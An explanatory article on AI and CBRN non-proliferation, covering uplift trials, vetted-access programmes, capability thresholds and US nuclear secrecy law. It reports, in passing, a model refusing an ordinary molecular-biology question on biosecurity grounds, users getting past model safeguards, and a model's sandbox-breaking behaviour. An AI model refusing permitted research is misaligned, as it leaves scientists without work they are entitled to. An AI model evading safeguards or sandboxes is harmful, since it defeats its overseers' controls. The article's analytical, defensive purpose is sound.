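# Restricted expert access to AI and classified knowledge in preventing the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

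## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and what is restricted

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through poison, disease, radiation or nuclear explosion. For decades governments have tried to stop these weapons, and the materials, equipment and knowledge needed for them, from reaching new holders. This effort is called non-proliferation. Governments pursue it chiefly by controlling materials and equipment and by keeping some of the knowledge secret.

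Knowledge of how to make these weapons can now also spread through advanced AI models. A chatbot that helps a vaccine researcher plan an experiment can also help someone who wants to start an outbreak, and the company running it often cannot tell from the question who is asking. Several developers have responded by withholding their models' most sensitive help from the public and giving more help to researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. A company may also need secret government information about weapons to judge how dangerous its model is. How much sense these restrictions make depends largely on the weapon, because each type is difficult to make for different reasons.

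### What stands in the way of each weapon

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting atomic nuclei and, in many designs, also from fusing them. The hard part of making one is obtaining fissile material, which in practice means uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit past success in catching secret programmes to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of the plants that make it. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium gives off detectable emissions or requires large buildings, whereas a team could do the final assembly in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore monitor the material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise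 not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Until 1991, however, inspectors largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq.

Allison and Herzog think AI matters for nuclear proliferation because a general-purpose model could replace some of the skilled staff a programme needs to produce its material and hide the work. They use a simple index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t and D is the world's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detectors ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve as commercial technology improves, while D rises in jumps, usually after a crisis. Allison and Herzog chose these numbers to structure the argument and did not measure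 them, so the index illustrates how detectors could lose their lead but is not evidence that they have. They also report Montgomery's objection that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with older ones. They reply that AI is already in everyday commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. This is a reasonable point, but those states would still need to obtain fissile material.

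A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The science is relatively simple, and the obstacle is getting a radioactive source strong enough to do serious harm. Hospitals, factories and research institutes hold such sources, normally under licence, so physical security and licensing matter more here than limiting what a chatbot can explain. Even by accident, a single source can kill. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic without knowing what the material was, and four people died.

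Chemical weapons use toxic substances to kill or injure. Making them requires precursors, the chemicals from which the finished agent is made. Many precursors have ordinary industrial uses, so governments license and track the trade in them. The makers also have to avoid poisoning themselves. A determined group can overcome both obstacles. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that several people who work on biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had money and trained chemists. It had also tried to make biological weapons but failed.

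Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, such as viruses and bacteria, or the toxins that organisms produce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) why it worries most about these weapons. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easily available laboratory equipment have weakened the material barriers that used to act as a passive defence. The remaining barrier is largely skill and knowledge, some of it tacit, meaning that experienced laboratory workers rarely write it down.

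Chatbots supply advice, so the case for restricting them is strongest where advice is the scarce resource. Whether they supply enough of it to matter is an empirical question about uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the other resources they already have. Developers have mostly set their priorities accordingly. The stricter protections that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered certain CBRN tasks, with biological weapons a major initial focus.

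### Knowledge with two uses

Most of the knowledge in dispute is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told reporters that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. In the same Irish Times article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that staff at pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous biological material all the time, under their own protocols.

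How far a government can restrict knowledge depends partly on its civilian uses. Uranium enrichment makes both reactor fuel and weapon material, so a state can "hedge", a term Allison and Herzog take from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state builds up its technical ability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision about a weapon. Warhead design has few civilian uses, so the law can restrict it with little loss to industry. The United States does so through a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers information that is secret from the moment it exists.

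Biological knowledge is not restricted in a comparable way. Medicine builds on research into how viruses enter cells. Scientists publish this research, and language models learn it in training. A developer could make its model refuse all advanced biology questions, but the refusals would mostly affect students, doctors and drug researchers. This has led to interest in exempting some users from such refusals.

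### Chatbots, biological AI tools and model weights

A general chatbot is trained on text of all kinds, from scientific papers to fiction. A biological AI tool is trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. A beginner with bad intentions can use a chatbot because it explains, plans and troubleshoots in plain language. A biological tool typically returns a structure, a score or a sequence. Its user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the result, so a trained scientist has more to gain from it than a novice does.

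The distinction between general models and specialised biological tools has started to blur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, describes two tests that the company ran with Dyno Therapeutics. One compared the model with 57 skilled human participants at analysing and designing RNA sequences. The other measured whether a general model could outdo specialised protein models at predicting a property of the viral shells used in gene therapy. Both tests gave a chatbot the sort of work that once required a specialist tool. A rule that applied only to biological AI tools would not cover general models used for such work.

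Restriction also depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run the model without supervision. Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and it could not call them back now if it wanted to. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and gives outsiders API access, which means that they use the model over a network while its owner can watch and limit what they do. For models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic lists the following protections:

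- classifiers, which are separate AI systems that label conversations as harmful or harmless and can block them in real time;
- controls on who may have an exemption from the classifiers;
- a bug bounty programme and threat intelligence;
- rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the AI safeguards;
- security against theft of the weights.

The other items on the list become much less effective if the last one fails, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier, and the company has no account to suspend. Vetted access, in which a developer gives verified users capabilities that it withholds from the public, also becomes much less effective, because it assumes that the developer controls the only route to the model.

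### Capabilities and secrets

People who argue for restricted access may mean access to either an AI capability (what a model will do for a particular user) or sensitive knowledge, which a government or another authorised body keeps secret whether or not AI is involved. An authorised body is an organisation with a legal or official mandate to hold such knowledge or to decide who may have it.

Anthropic's current models are an example of a restricted capability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released together on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are relaxed in Mythos for vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic is keeping this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. Help Net Security's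 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, responds instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted access programmes.

In the first flow, a company gives approved experts fuller answers from the same underlying model that the public uses. The experts learn no state secrets this way. A few people get even more access. In controlled trials of bioweapon planning, Anthropic gave participants a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, reasoning that testers cannot otherwise see the most that a model can do.

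In the second flow, officials bring secrets to a model to test it. Testers have to know which answers are correct and which of those would help an attacker, and the state may be the only one that knows. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that it does not, and it credits the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with valuable insights from voluntary testing before release. Companies depend on the state even more when testing for nuclear weapons risk, because their staff cannot lawfully look up the reference answers without the right clearance.

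The two arrangements carry different risks. An approved biologist might misuse the extra help, or lose control of the account to someone who would. When an official tests a model with secret material, that material might remain in a company's records, or the questions alone might reveal what worries the government. Access to Mythos does not entitle anyone to see classified documents, nor does a security clearance entitle anyone to use a model with relaxed safeguards.

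### Where the leading models stand

Developers decide when to restrict a capability partly by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they define in advance and tie to stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can functionally replace the handful of world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of them.

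Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic again did not trigger CB-2, and he agrees with the decision.

The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities without being certain that it has them. The summary of the model's card states outright that it does, but the body says that certainty is difficult and that the company has "conservatively" assumed the capability in earlier models. This caution is justified because, as Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand told reporters for the Irish Times article, nobody can test the whole path to a bioweapon without letting someone build one.

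The finding on CB-2 is also a judgement. No expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help at the level of a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch. The company still applied the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold. He has a point, because the CB-2 definition describes the kind of ability that would count but not the test result that would establish it. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raises the issue of dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so "not reached" in an older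 document may refer to a different threshold.

OpenAI uses a separate scale, its Preparedness Framework, and has treated its leading models as "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

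OpenAI's "High" level is similar to Anthropic's CB-1, but the two differ in several respects. Only OpenAI's definition fixes a baseline year. CB-1 extends to deploying the weapon and requires the potential for catastrophe, while High concerns creating the threat. The scales diverge more at the next level. OpenAI's "Critical" covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and also one that can carry out the full making of a known, regulated agent through connected equipment with no human intervention. The second kind of model could be Critical and still fall short of CB-2, because it need not involve anything novel. Each company also chooses its own tests and decides for itself whether a model has reached a level, so the labels alone are not enough to tell whether a High model and a CB-1 model are equally capable.

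These thresholds also do not cover all of CBRN. Anthropic's two are for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed nuclear and radiological risk among the subjects for further research and set no High or Critical level for them.

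## Whether access to AI makes such weapons easier to build

A developer that withholds biology or chemistry help from the public is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. Some people who want to cause mass harm lack the knowledge or skill to make a weapon.
2. An AI model can supply what they lack.
3. Withholding that help stops them, because they cannot easily get it elsewhere.
4. Approved experts lose little, because they can still get the help they need.

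The premises hold better for some weapons than for others. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and most of it is about whether AI can supply the missing knowledge and skill.

### Who lacks knowledge or skill

People with a motive for mass murder rarely have the expertise to commit it with a pathogen. Training as a virologist takes years of steady work among colleagues, and few people bent on killing strangers complete it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* contrasts the rarity of this combination with the fear of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that an AI model could replace the training, so that motive alone would be enough. The historical record supports the premise that lack of expertise has been a barrier. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited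 success because the work is so complex.

The premise fits nuclear weapons less well. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable people could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. It hired recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience and limited them to the open literature. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing and laboratory staff sent back a result. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

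These were trained physicists, and expert staff supplied the results that a test site would have given them, so a novice would probably have done much worse. They also never had to obtain fissile material, and nobody built the device. But if a few graduates could work out a basic design in a library sixty years ago, the secrecy of such designs cannot have been the main barrier to other countries building a bomb. Secrecy can delay a newcomer. It also protects more advanced knowledge, such as how to make a warhead smaller or more reliable, which is useful mainly to a government that already has the material. A group with no uranium or plutonium would gain little from a chatbot that explained weapon physics. Allison and Herzog's worry about AI is about producing that material, not designing the weapon.

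### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have AI models and the internet with similar people who have the internet alone. Both groups have the internet because search engines and videos already teach a great deal of biology, and advice that anyone could have looked up isn't uplift. The result is usually a ratio of success rates, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the AI users succeeded twice as often.

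*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy.

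Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots, but no instruction in the laboratory methods. They had to work out for themselves which procedures and materials to use. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the results.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, and two more finishers in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

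So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make most novices competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

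The trial found some signs that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

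After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times. The 95% credible interval (the range that the model gives a 95% probability of containing the true value) was 0.74 to 2.62, or from a moderate disadvantage to well over a doubling. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because it was chosen after the data were seen, but it uses far more of the data, and the most plausible reading of it is a modest benefit.

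### From one task to a whole weapon

Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding overall. Help with a few of the steps would hardly change the outcome, and Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with finding materials but not with the manual steps that follow.

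By the same arithmetic, AI would help an attacker much more if it improved every step instead of one. If it raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 71%, a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. If it helped that much with only one step, the chance would rise to 1.1%. Neither figure is a forecast, because real steps differ in difficulty and people can retry the ones that fail. With three attempts at each step, the chance without AI would be about 39%. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on two assumptions, that AI doesn't help with most of the steps and that failed steps are hard to retry. The second is often reasonable for someone working in secret with limited supplies.

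Uplift in a laboratory does not lead directly to a higher risk of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it reflects the fact that an attacker also needs a motive, materials, somewhere to work and a way to avoid arrest. The trial gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to hide.

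### Biology on a computer

AI users do much better on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

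AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. An odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two success rates, which here is about 3.5, still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

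One set, a long virology design exercise, showed no benefit from AI. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, which the researchers consider statistically similar. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If they are right, some of the uplift in other sets came from finding the right source quickly. That explanation is tentative, because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

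Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds who used AI wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a weapon. Better plans may make little difference, however, because the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that planning is usually what stops an attacker. Its participants had access to some of the same models and still rarely finished the practical work.

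### Tacit knowledge and plain mistakes

The usual explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. A newcomer may follow a correct protocol and still contaminate the samples, or fail to see that the cells are dying. Experienced workers notice and correct such problems, often without being able to say exactly what they noticed. If this is the main obstacle, a novice could get a perfect description of the work from a chatbot and still be unable to do it.

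Sceptics of AI uplift often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. Its failed biological weapons programme of the early 1990s had its own laboratories and a virologist among the cult's leaders. The cult released material in and around Tokyo several times, but investigators have not linked any deaths to those releases. Aum's chemists had more success, although their sarin was impure and their release method crude. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that chemical weapons seemed more accessible to such groups than biological ones.

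Aum's record shows that money and scientific degrees do not guarantee success, but it is less clear that the cult failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Scientists later identified its anthrax as a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease in people, so laboratory skill could not have made it a weapon. The cult also worked in secrecy under a leader whom few members dared to contradict, which made errors harder to find. Some of its failures seem to come from a lack of manual skill, and others from mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser could have caught.

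Evidence from the Boston trial is also mixed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, as one would expect if watching someone work teaches more than reading about it. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Participants had far more trouble with DNA assembly, where they had to choose the right fragments and reagents from a list and the models frequently recommended the wrong ones.

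In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed transcripts of the participants' chats. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, similarly complained in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Novices are poorly equipped to spot such errors. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, whereas a user's lack of manual skill would remain.

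People who think the tacit barrier is overrated add that a model can now do part of what a supervisor does for a student, such as looking at a photograph of a failed experiment, suggesting a cause and proposing what to try next. The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to measure this kind of help, and Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on it when working alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better by themselves than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

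Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They argue that a determined person can do much technical work by following explicit descriptions, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complicated chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They also held long dialogues with three models from 2024, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

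That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Brent and McKelvey are experts who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, whereas the novices in Boston often could not. Success in making explosives is also weak evidence of success in keeping living cells healthy. Their case does show that some knowledge called "tacit" could be written down but hasn't been. Still, coaching in words has limits even for professionals. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

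### What older results say about newer models

The Boston trial ended in August 2025 and every model in it is now out of date, but its results are still a reason for caution about benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Novices with access to it still struggled. A high score by a late-2026 model on a similar test would therefore not be enough to show that the model helps novices much in a laboratory.

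The trial's upper estimate of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 chatbots used by people with four hours of training in using them, so it is not an upper limit for newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. They expect novices to become better at getting help from AI, and they note that later systems may come with specialised biology tools or connections to automated laboratory equipment.

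Rodriguez and colleagues provide some evidence that the advice has already improved. They report that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, that a 2026 model recommended the correct ones, and that accuracy rose between the two dates. Bad advice on DNA assembly was one of the things that held participants back, so a repeat of the trial would probably show more uplift at that step. It is much harder to predict whether more people would finish the whole sequence, because they would still have to carry out the later steps by hand.

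Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so developers have to rely on computer-based tests, expert opinion and a trial of older models to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In August, RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that capabilities were advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The available evidence is consistent with that view, but also with a somewhat more worrying one.

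### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

The best-known case in chemistry involved specialists using a drug-discovery model, rather than novices using a chatbot. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of the small American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three co-authors described an experiment with one of the company's models. The company normally used the model to find promising medicines while avoiding toxic ones. The researchers had it look for toxicity instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many others were new, but the researchers did not make any of them.

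The study showed how easily a tool built for medicine can be used to design toxic molecules. It did not show that the new molecules would work as weapons or that anyone could make them, because their toxicity was only predicted. An attacker would still face the practical obstacles to making any chemical weapon. Many poisons are also already known. Aum used sarin, which chemists had discovered decades earlier, and its difficulties were in producing and dispersing the agent.

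New molecules could matter more to a state or a well-equipped group that wanted an agent not on official control lists. Such a group would probably employ chemists who could run their own model, as Urbina's team did. Refusals by a public chatbot would not have affected that team's experiment.

### What restriction costs researchers

Approved experts lose little from restrictions only if the approval process works and the restrictions block few people who have not applied. A small test from September 2026 suggests how far practice can fall short of these conditions. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models one question about a method for preparing patient samples so that laboratories can find the microbes in them. A colleague who specialises in molecular biology wrote the question and graded the answers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity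 grounds. The company's older Opus 5 answered and scored 75%, while two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85%.

The test used one question and one grader, so it is very weak evidence about which model is best at biology. It does show that the refusals extend to ordinary medical research, and the researcher says earlier versions refused questions about the structure of DNA. These refusals hinder scientists without special access, even if they often only have to switch to another model.

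Guerra accepts that limits on public access could slow science. According to Axios, she proposes tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists, but not the public, use the datasets most open to misuse. This could limit delays for people at well-known institutions, provided that approval is quick and the version available to approved users answers their questions. It would do less for people who would not think of applying, such as a student with a single question.

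### Which attackers the limits stop

A model's refusal to help stops an attacker only if the alternatives are worse. *Asking open models about molecular biology* reports that open-weight models readily answered a question that a closed model refused. Because the question was harmless, the result does not show that those models would help someone make a weapon. But if an open model can give equivalent help, a closed model's refusal delays the attacker by only a few minutes.

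The restrictions on closed models have not always been much of an obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants using AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming the safeguards. This is not conclusive, because the figure includes anyone who did not mention a problem, some of whom may never have had a question refused, and because protections were generally weaker at the time. Still, it is a reason not to assume a safeguard works merely because a company has installed one.

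In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy that treats access limits as one part of a larger defence. In a podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra, its lead author, divides the risk into three kinds: AI may give people uplift in acquiring a weapon, help them get round biosecurity controls on materials, or enable designs that do not exist in nature. Since an attacker may be able to get past any one protection, the strategy combines nine:

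- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems;
- one expands the screening of customers and products for the materials that go into biological weapons;
- three aim to deter attacks, through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to outbreaks;
- two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of AI use and the sharing of warning signs between companies and governments.

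RAND expects access limits to work best against a lone individual with few resources or little expertise, who may have no good substitute for the missing information or material. Well-funded groups and states can hire specialists, run their own models and buy equipment through other routes. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's finding that such actors "might be immune to access controls". RAND would counter them more through detection and by persuading them that an attack would cost too much or fail.

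This division makes sense, but Aum doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. The group had enough money and trained staff to work around many access limits, and its leader preached that the end of the world was near. Restrictions may not stop a group like that, and threats may not deter it because it is indifferent to the consequences. Preventing an attack would then depend on noticing the group in time. Japanese police did not raid Aum's main compound until two days after the Tokyo attack.

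## Classified and legally controlled knowledge

AI companies decide for themselves how much help with biology to withhold from the public, but governments have restricted knowledge of nuclear weapons by law since the 1940s. US law is unusually broad and can make information secret before any official has seen it.

### Information that is secret from the start

The US Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

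- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or how, so a physicist working at home with library books could in principle write something secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

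The idea comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and kept everything secret, including its own existence. According to a 1980 House committee report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set, the first draft of the 1946 atomic energy law favoured the free circulation of basic science and let officials restrict only the related technical information. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then made the Senate committee more cautious, and it dropped this distinction and created Restricted Data instead.

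Secrecy can reveal information. American physicists agreed in 1940 to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Two years later the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that their names no longer appeared in the journals, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb. An AI model that answered most physics questions but refused a narrow group could give a similar signal.

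Current regulations make the category narrower than the Act's definition suggests. Under *How is information initially determined to be RD?* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the Department of Energy may classify new information as Restricted Data only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to defence and security. The official who decides must consider whether experts already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or another state, and what the public would gain from it. The official may not classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials presume at the outset that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science, including biology, is not.

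Until that official decides, however, the department presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data, according to eCFR's *What is the purpose of this part?*. If a private person or company generated the information, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. This procedure fits awkwardly with the idea of a born secret, because information that is already secret should not need to be classified. The courts have not settled how the two fit together.

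### Other secrets and who may see them

Most American government secrets, including intelligence reports and military plans, are National Security Information, which an authorised official must decide to classify under an executive order, a presidential instruction with legal force. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify a private scientist's independent work. Documents classified under the order normally have a date for automatic declassification, but regulations forbid this for Restricted Data. Instead, federal law (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*) requires a continuous review of which Restricted Data the government could safely release. Both categories are marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage disclosure could do.

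The government also restricts some nuclear information that it has not classified. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information includes security plans for defence nuclear sites and some weapon details that were once Restricted Data. Readers need an official reason to see it, but not a security clearance. It is easy to confuse with Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. That category covers information mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed. Officials have decided they can protect this information like ordinary military secrets.

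A person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know to see classified information. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that the person is trustworthy. Need-to-know means that the person has a task that requires the information. According to the House report, the Atomic Energy Act applies both tests to Defense Department staff by requiring the head of their agency to certify that their duties require access and that granting it will not endanger the country. An engineer with a high clearance who works on warhead electronics therefore has no right to browse files on uranium enrichment. The need-to-know requirement limits how much any one disloyal or careless person can reveal.

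Britain relies more than the United States on officials' decisions and specific offences. Its Official Secrets Act 1989 applies mainly to civil servants, the armed forces, government contractors and people who receive leaks from them. Some narrower laws apply to everyone. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, for example, ministers can prohibit the disclosure of uranium enrichment technology. But Britain has no general equivalent of the American category of Restricted Data. A British student who worked out a weapon design from public sources would not automatically hold a state secret, although publishing the design might break another law.

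### The Progressive case

The only court case to test the born-secret idea directly began when The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, tried to check the facts in an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for the article. The magazine's editor wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was oppressive and ineffective.

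In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) recounted the dispute. On 27 February 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical details. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data at the Secret level. On 2 March they offered to help rewrite that portion so that the rest could appear. The magazine told them on 7 March that it would publish anyway, and the government sued the next day. On 9 March Warren temporarily blocked publication.

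The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government replied that some of it had never been published, and that public facts could become secret when combined. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, supported the government in a sworn statement.

Warren agreed that the article contained important concepts missing from public sources. He thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people.

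Warren stopped the article because he thought wrongly allowing it would be much worse than wrongly stopping it. A later court could correct a wrongful ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. Taken alone, this argument would justify censorship whenever the government described a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Warren also required evidence, and found that publication would speed up other countries' weapon programmes. But that finding depended largely on the judgement of officials and weapons scientists, and other experts disagreed with them.

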